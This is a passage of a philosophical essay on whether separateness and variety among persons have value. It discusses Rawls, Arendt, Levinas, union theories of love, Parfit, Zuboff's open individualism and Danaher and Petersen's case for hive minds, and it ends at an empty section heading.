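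Whether a large enough merged mind could escape the argument depends on why the goods conflict. A surgeon has no time to become a concert pianist as well, but a mind with many streams of activity could do both. A hermit's solitude is harder to combine with company. If one part of the merged mind sits alone on a hillside while fully aware of another part's noisy family dinner, it isn't alone as the hermit is. If it doesn't know about the dinner, the barrier between the two parts is much like the one between two people. Other conflicts, such as the one between a citizen's liberty and equality with other citizens, involve goods that exist only among people. A merged mind would avoid these conflicts only because it would contain no separate people.

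So a merged mind could have far more than any of us, though not everything. How much this matters depends on how many goods, like solitude, it would lack, and Berlin gives no estimate. Someone who longs for union might think solitude a small loss.

Berlin also mentions the fallacy of treating a social group as literally a person, so that when it disciplines its members they are only disciplining themselves. If the members' minds truly fused, this description would be accurate. But his warning would still apply to anyone who claimed to speak for the merged mind before it existed.

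Humboldt thought people could make up for the narrowness of a single life by associating with others. Rawls, who is better known for objecting that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons, developed this idea into an account of what holds a good society together. Section 79 of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) contrasts a social union with a "private society", whose members put up with their institutions only for what each gets out of them. In a social union, people share a final end and value the common activity for itself. Wanting the same thing isn't enough, since the American Civil War generals Grant and Lee both wanted to hold Richmond and this didn't make them a community. Players in a match do have a shared end, because both sides want a good game and neither can produce one alone.

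Rawls thinks people need such unions because nobody can develop all their abilities. He imagines an orchestra in which every musician could have learned any of the instruments equally well. Each perfects one instrument, and by playing together they realise the abilities of the whole group.

These musicians don't need to have different natures. Rawls allows in a footnote that the members of a group may have similar powers, and he warns against confusing social union with the high value Mill put on diversity. Three copies of one violinist could therefore form a trio if one took up the cello and another the piano. The same footnote cites Kant, who said that a person would have to live a vastly long time to learn to use all their natural capacities fully. This suggests that the players specialise only because life is short. If so, Rawls's argument has the same gap as Humboldt's, since a mind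 made by merging the whole orchestra could play every part.

Rawls's example of a game is harder for a merged mind to reproduce. In a good game of chess, neither player knows what the other is planning. A mind that contained both players would know both plans, just as James's all-inclusive mind would know what was in the lover's letter. Rawls also says that people who are secure in their own abilities come to enjoy the excellence of others, and that we shouldn't wish to overcome our dependence on other people. A merged orchestra could produce the same sound, but its cellist couldn't delight in someone else's oboe playing. That pleasure requires at least two people, though they could be very alike.

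### Speaking to someone else

Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist who settled in the United States, made plurality a condition of politics. Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, distinguishes three activities:

- *Labour* keeps us alive. We grow food, eat it and have to grow more.
- *Work* makes things that last, such as tables and houses.
- *Action* starts something new among other people, usually through speech.

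Action is the only activity that goes on directly between people, so it is the one that depends on the fact that "men, not Man, live on the earth".

According to Arendt, human plurality combines equality and distinctness. People must be equals to understand one another, but they need speech only because they are distinct, since simple signs would be enough to communicate identical wants. She separates distinctness from otherness, which even two stones have. Living things also vary, but only human beings can express how they differ, and in them otherness and distinctness become uniqueness.

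Arendt thinks speech and action reveal *who* somebody is. When we try to put this into words, we end up describing *what* they are, listing gifts and failings that other people could share. We learn who someone was from their life story. They began it, but they aren't its author, because other people's plans interfered with everything they did. This is why Arendt says we know better who Socrates was than who Aristotle was, although Socrates wrote nothing.

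This seems to support both numerical distinctness and variety, and Arendt says that action would be an "unnecessary luxury" if people were endless repetitions of one model. But her contrast between "who" and "what" weakens the case for variety. If two exact copies of a woman settled in different towns, and one started a newspaper while the other led a strike, they would start with the same qualities but soon have different stories. By Arendt's account, each would be somebody in her own right. Her account requires many people who can surprise one another, which they could do without being very different in character.

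Arendt's remarks on forgiveness seem to offer only a weak argument against merging minds. She says that people can't undo what they have done, so they need others to release them from it. They can't forgive themselves, because we forgive a deed for the sake of the person who did it, and we can't see who we are ourselves. A merged mind would therefore have no one to forgive it. But forgiveness is a remedy for a trouble that comes from living among others, and a being without that trouble would lose little by lacking the remedy.

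Arendt's stronger claim is that action matters apart from what it achieves. If that is right, plurality is part of something good in itself, and fusing minds would abolish it. She mostly describes the value of action instead of arguing for it, and her description won't persuade everyone. She complains that philosophers since Plato have ranked contemplation above politics. Plotinus ranked it far above, and he would say that a soul at rest in the One has no reason to miss public life.

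Emmanuel Levinas, a Lithuanian-born French philosopher, based ethics on meeting another person. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he argues that Western philosophy has usually tried to understand things by fitting them into a system, a "totality" in which each thing gets its meaning from its place. Another person doesn't fit into such a system. I may think of a stranger as a dull dentist, but he can always answer me, and when he does he is more than my idea of him. Levinas calls this way of presenting oneself the "face". He compares it to Descartes's idea of God, an idea of something infinite that no finite mind can contain.

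For Levinas, the first thing we encounter in a face is a demand, above all the demand not to kill. He argues that killing someone doesn't master what resisted the killer, because that person is no longer there. He also thinks I am responsible for others whether or not they accept any responsibility for me, whereas Arendt's citizens meet as equals.

Levinas says that no quality of another person makes them other. If we differed only as a tall man differs from a short one, we would belong on one scale, and so to one system. He therefore defends the numerical distinctness of persons but gives no support to variety among them. An exact copy of me would still be somebody else to me. Levinas also rejects the idea that separate beings have fallen from a unity to which they long to return. The desire for another person, as he understands it, is unlike hunger, which comes from a lack and ends when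 we eat, because it isn't a lack that having them could fill.

Jacques Derrida objected to Levinas in 1964 that I can recognise the other person as a person only if I take him to be a self as I am, and that otherwise he would be no more to me than a stone. This seems right, but Levinas can accept it and still say that what I owe the other person doesn't depend on the resemblance.

Levinas gives a strong reason not to absorb somebody who wants to remain separate, but it is less clear what follows about the value of separateness. The case is different when two people both want to merge, because neither overrides the other, and once merged they can no longer wrong each other. Levinas could reply that they can no longer be kind to each other either. That is a loss if kindness is good in itself, but not if its only point is to meet needs that the merged mind wouldn't have.

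### Love as a joint identity

Arendt was wary of love because she thought passion destroys the space between people, the shared world that connects and separates them as a table does the people sitting around it. She thought lovers have no such space until a child comes between them. Several philosophers of the 1980s agreed that love removes a boundary, but they valued it for that reason. According to *Personal Love and Intimacy*, they held that lovers form a "we" in which the boundaries between their identities blur or disappear. They meant this to explain why love is more intimate than ordinary goodwill.

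The American philosopher Robert Solomon, in *About Love* (1988), understood romantic love as a shared identity, in which two people come to define themselves in terms of each other. Nozick gave a more detailed version in "Love's Bond", an essay in *The Examined Life* (1989). In his account, lovers join their well-being, so that something bad that happens to one also happens to the other. They also pool some of their autonomy by giving up the right to decide certain things alone, such as where to live. Each acquires a new identity as part of the "we", and wants other people to know about it. Nozick pictures the couple as two closed shapes with the line between them erased where they meet.

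Nozick's theory explains why people in love don't want to "trade up" to a partner with better qualities. Someone who identifies with the "we" would destroy part of an extended self by doing so.

Alan Soble, another American philosopher, argued in his 1997 essay "Union, Autonomy, and Concern" that union leaves no room for something essential to love. His objection goes roughly as follows:

1. If I love someone, I want her good for her own sake, even when it costs me something.
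2. This is possible only if her good is distinct from mine.
3. If we completely pool our well-being, there is no longer her good and mine, only ours.
4. So complete union makes that kind of concern impossible.

If a man gives up a job he enjoys so that his wife can take one in Lisbon, we would ordinarily call this a sacrifice. But if the couple share a single well-being, he has simply acted prudently in his own interest. Schopenhauer faced much the same difficulty when he explained compassion by saying that the helper and the sufferer are one, since helping another person then becomes a way of helping oneself.

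Ten years earlier, in *The Unity of Romantic Love*, Soble (1987) had called the passion for union the central element of romantic love. This is compatible with his later argument, since people can long for a union that would end their concern for each other. For that reason, the lovers in Aristophanes' story might have been wise to refuse Hephaestus's offer to join them.

Union theorists can reply that the third step describes more union than they want. In Nozick's picture, the line disappears only where the shapes meet, and he says that each lover needs the other to remain an independent person. Solomon thought love always involves a pull between union and independence. In 1998 Marilyn Friedman compared a couple to a federation, whose members act together for many purposes but keep their own governments. Neil Delaney had already proposed a milder theory, in which love is a desire for deep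 unity. *Love as Union and Difficulties Related to That*, a thesis on his theory, finds that even this theory leaves a tension between identifying too closely with the beloved's interests and appreciating the beloved without appropriating them.

They can also question the second step. A father is miserable when his daughter fails an exam, so her good is in a sense part of his. But he is miserable because he already cared about her for her own sake, so it doesn't follow that he helps her revise to spare himself.

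Both replies are good defences of love as people know it, but they don't help anyone who thinks fusion is the perfection of love, because both require separate people, whether the members of a federation or a father and his daughter.

A more radical answer denies the first step. Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, quote the philosopher David Velleman, who holds that love is an attitude towards the beloved "but not toward any result at all". If he is right, I can love someone without aiming to do her good. They contrast this with Kierkegaard's *Works of Love*, whose title suggests that love involves acting. Velleman's view weakens Soble's objection, but it doesn't affect McTaggart's point that love between persons requires at least two persons.

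The argument from love therefore supports keeping people numerically distinct. It doesn't show that lovers must be unlike each other, although they may well find each other more interesting if they are. Their refusal to trade up to a better partner suggests that they also value a particular person and wouldn't accept an equally lovable stranger instead.

### Keeping the people who exist

Refusing to trade up need not depend on a shared identity. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, extended this refusal to everything of value. In *Rescuing conservatism*, a paper published two years after his death, Cohen (2011) describes and defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He thinks we value a fine painting itself, not just the beauty in it. If we cared only about the amount of beauty in the world, we should gladly burn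 the painting to get a slightly finer one.

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing apart from the amount or type of value in it. We may value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to us. His example of the second is an eraser he had used since his first years as a lecturer. It had worn nearly round, but he didn't want to exchange it for a new one. He also suggests, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

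Particular value explains what is lost when we replace the swimmer with a stranger who enjoys life as much, even if the swimmer is a recluse whom nobody would miss. Personal value can't explain this loss, because it depends on somebody's attachment, but it does explain why a mother wouldn't exchange her son for a kinder and cleverer boy. A sceptic can say that her refusal shows only what love is like, and that it would be odd to conclude that the world is better with her son in it than with the other boy. On Cohen's account of particular value, even strangers who don't love the son have a reason to want him to go on existing.

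This claim is hard to test on people because they also have rights and wishes. Suppose a hospital can either keep a sick woman alive for thirty years or use the same money to help a couple have a child, who would live for thirty slightly happier years. Most of us would save the woman. But she wants to live, and nobody yet exists who wants to be born, so we can explain our choice without appealing to a bias towards existing value. A painting has no wishes, so the painting example may be better evidence for Cohen's view.

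In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three ways of justifying a bias toward preserving existing valuable things. One appeals to the fact that a thing already exists, another to our attitude of valuing it, and a third to how a change affects the thing itself. He raises problems for the first two and suggests that the third can solve them. The third extends naturally to people, since destroying someone affects that person, while failing to create someone affects nobody.

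Cohen didn't think we should always preserve existing things. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection in which the paper appeared, describes the bias as not absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen declines to say how far we should honour this truth when it conflicts with other truths. So we can't tell from his paper how much happier the replacements would have to be before we ought to accept them.

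The bias gives no reason to create variety. In a village of a thousand contented people who are almost exactly alike, it is a reason to keep all of them, but it has no bearing on whether the next child should be different. It protects a varied population only by protecting the people in it. If they die of old age and their children all turn out alike, nobody has destroyed a person to bring this about. We could object to the change by counting ways of life, as well as people, among the valuable things that exist, but that would only be a reason to keep the ways of life we already have.

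Whether the bias counts against fusion depends on whether people survive being merged. If two people cease to exist when they merge, Cohen's view gives us some reason to stop them, even if the resulting mind would be better than either. If both survive as parts of that mind, they haven't been replaced. If the world had only ever contained one great mind, the same bias would be a reason not to break it up into people.

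## The separateness of persons and its denial, since 1970

Whether two people could survive being merged depends partly on how deep the boundary between them is. From 1970, moral philosophers argued about this boundary because they wanted to know whether a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. Some concluded that the boundary matters less than we think, and a few that it doesn't exist.

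### One large loss and many small gains

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that sacrificing one person's happiness for another's is very different from giving up one pleasure for another within a single life. Rawls made this an objection to utilitarianism in section 5 of *A Theory of Justice*. It is rational for one person to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and Rawls says utilitarians extend this principle to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and organises society as a sensible person organises a life. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick added that there is no social being that makes sacrifices for its own good. There are only different people, and a person we use to benefit the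 rest does not benefit from the sacrifice.

Suppose a town wants to flood Nadia's farm to make a reservoir. Nadia would lose 60 units of well-being, and each of her hundred neighbours would gain 1 from cheaper water. Total well-being would rise by 40, so a utilitarian would build the reservoir. Now suppose a man can have a painful operation that would lower his well-being by 60 units but make each of the next hundred months better by 1. The numbers are the same, but most of us would recommend the operation and hesitate about the reservoir. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) asks why so many people accept maximising the good within a life but not across lives. The natural answer is that the patient himself enjoys the better months, while Nadia gets nothing from her neighbours' cheaper water.

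Utilitarians can reply that they accept that Nadia and her neighbours are separate people, but think an outcome can be better even when nobody compensates the losers. Sidgwick had called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental". This position is consistent, so the objection is more a description of what is hard to accept about utilitarianism than a refutation of it. Those who made the objection also disagreed about what should replace utilitarianism. Nozick used the objection to defend strict individual rights, and Rawls used it to defend principles that favour the worst off.

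The objection is about how to treat separate people once they exist. If Nadia and her neighbours were exact copies of one another, her complaint would be just as good, so it doesn't support the claim that variety is good. It doesn't show that separateness is good, either. In a world with only one mind, nobody could be made worse off for somebody else's benefit, and a believer in fusion might count that as an advantage.

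### Parfit's cases

Parfit thought the objection seemed stronger than it was because people misunderstand what makes a life a single life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he defended reductionism about persons, the view that a person's existence consists only in physical and psychological facts and their connections. He rejected the common belief that there is a further fact about who someone is, as there would be if each of us had a soul.

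In one of his cases, about division, Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets, and that an accident ruins his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put half into each brother's body. He assumes that each half can support his memories and character, so two people wake up who both seem to remember being Derek Parfit. If the surgeons had saved only one half, he would have survived, since people do survive the loss of a hemisphere. But he can't be both of the people who wake up, because they are two people, and one could go blind while the other kept his sight. Nothing makes him one of them rather than the other. It seems to follow that he is neither, and so has ceased to exist. Yet this is hardly as bad as dying, since everything that would have counted as survival with one half is there twice over. Parfit concludes that what matters is that someone in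 the future is psychologically connected to us, by memory, intention and character, and not that this person is us. Someone connected to us in this way normally is the same person, but not in the case of division.

His spectrum cases challenge the idea that identity is all or nothing. In one, scientists replace some proportion of Parfit's cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. If they replace 1%, he is still there, but if they replace them all, they have destroyed him and made a copy of Garbo. A believer in the further fact has to say that somewhere in between, replacing a few more cells ends Parfit's existence, although the people on either side of this line are almost exactly alike. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He thinks that in the middle of the range the question "Would that be me?" is empty. We could know everything that had happened and still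 have no answer, because there would be nothing else to find out.

Surgeons have divided people's minds to some extent by cutting the bundle of nerves that joins the two hemispheres of the brain, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In experiments in the 1960s, a patient shown the word "spoon" on the left would deny having seen anything and then pick out a spoon with the left hand. Parfit (1987) takes such cases as evidence that a mind is unified because its experiences are conscious together, not because a single lasting subject has them all.

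### What follows for distribution

Parfit concluded that the boundaries between lives matter less morally than we thought, because what holds each life together is less deep. He also concluded that principles about how to distribute benefits and burdens among people may matter less. If a life is only a set of connected experiences, it becomes more plausible to care more about how good the experiences are and less about whose they are.

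We can use Nadia's case to show what it would mean for such principles to lose weight. Suppose that we multiply an uncompensated loss by some number *w* before comparing it with the gains. The reservoir is then justified if 100 is greater than 60*w*, or when *w* is below 5/3. Someone who starts with *w* = 2 gets 100 − 120 = −20 and would leave the farm alone. If reading Parfit lowers their *w* to 1.2, they get 100 − 72 = 28 and would flood it. A utilitarian starts with *w* = 1. Parfit claimed only that lowering *w* is more plausible if reductionism is true, not that he had proved we should lower it.

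Reductionism could also make distributive principles apply more widely. If a woman of fifty is only weakly connected to the girl she was at seven, then making the girl miserable with piano practice for the woman's benefit looks a little like flooding Nadia's farm. *The Just Soul* (2014) compares a conflict between you and a man called Doug with one between your day self and your night self. Most philosophers would say that you have a duty to compromise with Doug rather than coerce him, but that your day self may coerce your night self. This difference is harder to explain if the unity of a life is shallow. So someone persuaded by Parfit could become less worried about flooding Nadia's farm or more worried about making the girl practice.

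After the line about the glass tunnel, Parfit says that there is still a difference between his life and other people's, but a smaller one. "Other people are closer", he writes, and he cares less about the rest of his own life and more about theirs. He is reporting only how a change of belief affected him, and he admits that others may find the same truth depressing. Even in his own case, he describes greater concern for people who are still separate from him.

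### Do other people come any closer?

Parfit's inference from weaker unity to weaker separateness is open to question. Finding out that an island is loose sand and not solid rock doesn't show that it is any nearer to the next island. Similarly, my first day at school may be less closely tied to me than I supposed, but this doesn't tie me to a stranger's first day. The connections that Parfit thinks important are plentiful within each life and very rare between lives. If they are what matters, the boundary between Nadia and her neighbours is about as clear as before. Parfit can answer that the difference between my distant future and a stranger's has become a matter of degree. This does change how I should think about myself in forty years, but it has less effect on how the town should treat Nadia this year.

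Mark Johnston, an Australian philosopher, replied more generally in the 1990s that our ordinary concern for ourselves, our friends and our families never rested on a belief in a deep further fact. Parents' love for their children doesn't depend on a theory about souls, so they lose no reason to love them if the theory is false. Parfit had reasoned that if being the same person consists just in certain lower-level facts, it can matter only if those facts do. Johnston objected that if everything consists in facts about particles, and no such fact matters by itself, the same reasoning would imply that pain and friendship don't matter. Parfit answered in 1995 that his reasoning applies only where the higher-level fact is another description of the same situation, which he thought was true of personal identity but not of pain.

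Johnston was willing to treat division as a special case, in which it is reasonable to care about both resulting people as we would about ourselves. He denied that we can learn much from it about what matters in lives that don't divide. This seems the better way to understand Nadia's complaint. She says that the farm was hers and that other people have the water, and she can say this without any opinion about what her identity consists in.

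Korsgaard replied in 1989 that we need to think of ourselves as unified because we have to act. I have one body, and it can't both go to the station and stay at home, so I must settle conflicts among my desires and make plans that I will later carry out. On her account persons are separate because they are separate agents, whatever the metaphysics. This gives a clear reason for the boundary between persons but makes it a fairly practical matter. If two people had to decide everything together, the boundary would presumably expand to include them both.

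Others think Parfit is wrong about what we are. In *Personal Identity and the Self*, Madden (2024) introduces the animalist claim that each of us is a biological organism. If so, there are as many of us as there are human animals, even if the experiences within one animal are loosely connected. Brain transplants are the hardest case for animalists, because many people feel sure that they would go with the brain and leave the rest of the animal behind.

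### One subject everywhere

Parfit thought that the difference between lives was smaller than it seemed. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) argued that there is no such difference. He calls his view universalism, a form of open individualism, and says that it began in 1961 with a thought he had as a schoolboy about exchanging brains.

Zuboff imagines your brain at one end of a table and an exact duplicate at the other, with a scientist feeding both the same signals, so that each supports an experience just like the one you are having now. If the scientist swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, you surely haven't moved to the far end of the table. The same goes for the second, third and fourth quarters. But the result is then the same as if the scientist had exchanged the two whole brains, and in that case we would say that you *had* moved. Zuboff concludes that there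 was only ever one experience and one subject, present in both brains. Similarly, two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* contain one novel and one Huck, and swapping their pages does nothing to him.

Zuboff extends this argument beyond exact duplicates by adapting a case of Parfit's. You want to hear a concert on the radio, but you also have to study something dull. You press a button that temporarily disconnects the halves of your brain, and you arrange for the concert to reach only the right half and the studying only the left. If a stroke had left you with either half alone, you would have had that half's experience. Zuboff therefore thinks that you will have both experiences, though neither will include any awareness of the other. In his view, an experience is yours because of its immediacy, the first-person way in which it is present to whoever is having it. Since every experience has this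 quality, they are all yours.

Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, argues instead that a split-brain patient has two minds and two subjects of experience but is still one person. Parfit would say of the swapped quarters that there is no deep fact about where you are at the end. Zuboff accepts that answer for the brains, which can be partly one brain and partly another, but not for the subject, because he thinks an experience is either wholly mine or not mine at all. He also uses a series of cases much like Parfit's spectrum. You would still have existed if one of your atoms had been different, or one of your memories, and so on by small steps until we reach everyone else. Both philosophers find it incredible that there could be a sharp line in the series. Parfit gives up the assumption that identity is all or nothing, whereas Zuboff keeps it and so has to say that there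 is no line anywhere. Most people who take these cases seriously will probably find Parfit's response easier to accept.

The American philosopher Daniel Kolak gave open individualism its name in *I Am You* (2004). He contrasted it with "closed" individualism, the ordinary view that each of us is a different subject who lasts through time, and with "empty" individualism, the view that there is no lasting subject. He compared people to the oceans, which we distinguish by lines on a map although the water is continuous. Garrett Thomson objected in 2008 that even if Kolak has shown that there aren't many subjects, it doesn't follow that there is one, because a subject may not be the sort of thing we can count.

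### Zuboff's hotel

Zuboff puts most weight on an argument from probability:

1. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm cell reached one particular egg. About 200 million were competing, and if any other had won, your parents would have had a different child.
2. The same was true when your mother and your father were conceived. The chance that all three conceptions went the right way is 1 in 200,000,000³, or 1 in 8 septillion (8 × 10²⁴), and earlier ancestors make the odds much worse.
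3. If universalism is true, you would have existed whichever sperm won, because you are any conscious being that comes along.
4. You do exist. This is only to be expected if universalism is true and almost incredible if the ordinary view is, so you should infer that universalism is true.

He defends the last step with a story about an enormous hotel with a drugged sleeper in every room. In the hard game, the organisers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a pattern chosen in advance. (Zuboff says this is as unlikely as the three conceptions, though matching those odds would take about 83 tosses.) In the easy game, they wake everybody. If you wake up and don't know which game they played, you should bet heavily on the easy one. Bayes' theorem tells us to multiply the initial odds by the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under each theory. If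 the games were equally likely beforehand and your chance of waking in the hard one was 1 in 8 septillion, the odds are now 8 septillion to 1 in favour of the easy game. A visitor whom the organisers always take to see someone awake can't draw this conclusion, because the visit would have looked the same in either game. Zuboff thinks that you are in the sleeper's position when you consider your own existence, and in the visitor's when you consider other people's.

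Zuboff restated the argument in his December 2025 book *Finding Myself*. In the version discussed on the forum LessWrong as *A brief proof that you are every conscious thing*, the hard game requires a thousand coin tosses to match a list, which is about as unlikely as 37 conceptions in a row.

In Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, Robert Lawrence Kuhn raises what he regards as the obvious objection, that only people who came into existence can wonder why they did, so we shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves among them. Zuboff replied that only a sleeper who has woken can reason about the hotel, and that this doesn't spoil the reasoning. He seems to be right about that. Kuhn still accepts the objection, though he says he isn't comfortable with it.

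A better objection is that the hotel's sleepers have no counterpart before conception. In the hotel, you were in your room before anyone tossed a coin, and you could have slept for ever. But you didn't exist before your parents met, so if another sperm had won, nobody would have missed out. One critic in the discussion of *A brief proof that you are every conscious thing* compares your existence to the order of a shuffled pack of cards. Any order is very improbable, but it is a coincidence only if it matches something, such as the order of a second pack, and your existence has nothing to match. Another critic considers an existing man called Joe. The same sperm meet the same eggs whichever theory is true, so Joe's existence is equally likely on both theories and isn't evidence for one over the other.

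A defender in the same discussion replies that the evidence should be "I exist" and not "Joe exists". But Joe also knows that he is this man, with these parents. The ordinary view and universalism both make it very unlikely, and equally so, that this man would be born. Both also imply that if he was born, Joe was bound to be him, though on universalism Joe is everybody else as well. Joe's full evidence therefore favours neither theory. Zuboff would say that the ordinary view makes Joe's birth a coincidence *for Joe*, because he is tied to himself whether he wins or loses. But that again assumes the sleeper, a Joe who would have been there to lose if this man had not been born.

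Zuboff had earlier made a similar argument about the universe. Its laws seem to suit life remarkably well, and he took this as evidence for many universes with different laws. The logician Robert Stalnaker objected in 1974 that someone who survives a long game of Russian roulette can't infer that many other people have been playing. Zuboff eventually agreed, and concluded that many universes would explain our luck only if we would have come to exist in whichever one produced life. He turned Stalnaker's objection into a further argument for universalism. This argument depends on the same assumption, that each of us was a candidate for existence before we existed.

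Even if the argument did refute the ordinary view, universalism wouldn't follow. A reductionist can deny that there is any deep fact about who I am, and then there is no enormous luck to explain.

### From being one to becoming one

Suppose universalism is true all the same. Zuboff concludes from it that individual rights and retributive punishment rest on a mistake, since the murderer and the victim are the same subject, and that we should have equal concern for all sentient beings. This concern would be a wider self-interest, so altruism would be impossible. Schopenhauer's account of compassion had the same difficulty. Nadia's loss would be like the pain of the operation, because the subject who loses the farm also gets the water. She might reply that she will never taste the water, whereas the patient will enjoy his better months. Zuboff answers that you don't remember the fifth bite of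 your breakfast 38 days ago either, and it was still yours. Kolak was more cautious about what follows. He imagined a poor family asking a rich man for shelter, and held that their all being the same person doesn't by itself oblige the man to take them in.

Neither of them concludes that people should merge. That would be an odd conclusion, because if there is already only one subject, joining people together can't reduce the number. Zuboff also insists that the unity he believes in has no mechanical effects. It doesn't make telepathy possible or connect the two halves of a divided brain. Your experiences and your neighbour's remain as cut off from each other as they would be if you were two subjects. Fusion could still change how much experience is conscious together, but the fact that all experience has one subject doesn't tell us whether more of it *should* be conscious together. Zuboff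 compares consciousness to writing, which is the same thing in every book, and it would be strange to infer from this that we ought to bind all books into one volume.

We need a premise about value to get from "we are one" to "we should become one". One candidate is that it is good for a subject to know what it is. This might be true, but reading Zuboff would be enough to gain that knowledge, and Shankara thought that liberation required only knowledge. A feeling of union wouldn't add much evidence that we are one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), Gómez Emilsson, who studies consciousness, says that people convinced by a mystical experience that all is one may only have had their sense of self change.

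Separation may also make us lonely, selfish or cruel, but that would only make merging useful.

The missing premise is that experiences are better in themselves when they are conscious together than when the same experiences occur apart. Nothing in open individualism supports this, and someone who believes in many subjects could accept it just as easily. Zuboff's own example also counts against it as a general rule. The person with the button is one subject either way, and disconnects the two halves so that the studying won't spoil the concert. Open individualists can even prefer difference, since a subject who will live every life might well hope that the lives won't all be the same. MacAskill uses the thought that we are all one to defend variety.

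## Identical copies and merged minds, since 1981

In 1981 the Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that an artificial link could join two people's brains, much as the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that surgeons cut in split-brain patients, joins the two hemispheres. He reasoned that our hemispheres are rather independent systems that have had to learn to communicate, so brains in different heads could learn to do it too. In a passage that Danaher and Petersen quote, he says that people with such a link would understand each other as the right hemisphere understands the left, "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally". He thought hockey teams and ballet companies would benefit greatly from it.

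Churchland wanted to show that science might one day replace ordinary talk of beliefs and desires, and he didn't ask whether joining brains would be good. Danaher and Petersen took up that question in 2020. Danaher announced their answer that year in a blog post, *In Defence of the Hivemind Society (New Paper)*, and invited ridicule as well as criticism.

### A case for merging

Danaher and Petersen use "hive mind" in two senses. In the broad sense, a close couple or a well-run company may already be one, because its members together can count as a further agent. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective. They can no longer be identified as separate agents and no longer have moral value of their own. There is no sharp line between the two senses. Two people who felt the same toothache but disagreed about everything would have merged a good deal in their experiences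 but not at all in their beliefs.

Their first argument is meant only to make people willing to consider the idea. Moral norms vary enormously between periods and cultures. A white man in eighteenth-century Europe would probably have endorsed slavery and legal torture and denied women the rights men had. Since norms change this much, we should be open to the possibility that ours, including individualism, are wrong.

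This gives merging very little support, because the same reasoning applies to any way of life we now reject. Also, the changes Danaher and Petersen cite, the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, gave individuals more protection, so if they show any trend, it is away from the hive mind.

Tim Christie, a philosopher who imagined a similar collective in 2009, objected that its morality would be so unlike ours that we can hardly picture it. Danaher and Petersen answer that we could get there gradually, by steps we would each time approve of under our present values. At first, a woman at a party might silently tell her husband that she wants to leave. Later, a grandmother might watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, and later still people might feel one another's emotions directly. This makes the hive mind less alien, but people can also fall into ruinous debt through purchases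 that each looked reasonable. Danaher and Petersen acknowledge that being tempted by greater connection doesn't show that we should give in.

Second, they argue that merging could be desirable. They require only that it secure some goods (intimacy, achievement, impartiality and meaning) and make up for serious losses. It doesn't have to preserve everything we value, since no way of life does that. Devoted parents, for example, often give up some success at work.

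The argument from achievement is that humans depend on collective intelligence and will need more of it as research gets harder. Some scientific papers already contain more than any one of their authors understands, and it matters much more that someone cures cancer than who does it. These points are true, but they support better cooperation. Research teams write those papers without merging into one mind, so we would need a reason to think that only a single mind could go further.

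Merging is supposed to make people impartial, because individualism encourages them to favour themselves, and a being that recognised no distinctions between agents would be perfectly altruistic. Soble's difficulty about love applies here too, since looking after yourself isn't altruism. A merged village could also be as selfish towards the next village as any individual is towards a neighbour. Danaher and Petersen accept that individualism also produces virtues, including care, courage and charity, and claim only that there are other good ways to live.

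They use Nozick's idea that people find meaning by going beyond their limits and becoming part of a larger unity. They add that merging may be a practical way to live longer. Companies outlast their founders, and a person who became part of a collective might last as long as it did.

### Objections and replies

Danaher and Petersen consider three objections. The first is that we can't give up individualism because it isn't just a belief. Korsgaard had argued that one body must act as one agent, and Christie that humans are physically separate organisms, unlike the bees in a hive. Danaher and Petersen make four replies:

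- Our culture already resembles a hive, in that people contribute to results that none of them fully grasps.
- Some people don't feel much like lasting individuals. The British philosopher Galen Strawson describes himself as a succession of short-lived selves, and many Buddhists deny that there is a self.
- Korsgaard and Christie both accept that their arguments depend on present technology, and would lapse if we could join bodies or no longer needed to act through separate ones.
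- A hive mind might simply be a larger individual, in which case it could keep much of what we value about individuality.

The reply about technology seems right. The reply about Strawson is weaker, because someone who feels like a series of selves still has only one body. The last reply weakens some of the earlier arguments, because if merging produces a larger individual, that individual could be just as lonely, partial and afraid of death as we are.

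The second objection is that regimes that put the group above the individual have killed millions. Danaher and Petersen answer that communists wanted to end capitalism, not to create a single mind, and that earlier attempts at collective life may have failed because people really were separate. Their answer would matter little during a transition to a single mind, when most people would still be separate and some would claim to speak for the whole.

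The third objection is about consent. If individuals don't ultimately matter, it seems odd to insist on their permission, and perhaps nobody can validly agree to stop being an individual, just as nobody can validly agree to be a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that consent matters as long as individuals do, including while they are deciding whether to join. They also think slavery is a poor comparison, because a slave is still an individual, though not a free one. People who keep enough individuality inside the hive should be free to leave. For those who don't, joining is more like voluntary euthanasia, except that some of their experience continues in the collective. They suggest that people try milder forms before doing anything irreversible.

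The comparison with euthanasia doesn't fit well with the promise of a longer life, because if joining a hive mind ends the self, that self can't also survive by joining. Danaher and Petersen could drop the word "self" and say that what matters in survival continues, as Parfit said about division. But they would then have to show that enough of a person's memories and intentions stay together after merging, and nobody could pick that person out in a hive mind in the narrow sense.

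They conclude that a hive mind is one legitimate and desirable possibility, and say explicitly that it is not the best or the only one. Their argument does not require separation to be bad in itself.

### What could go wrong

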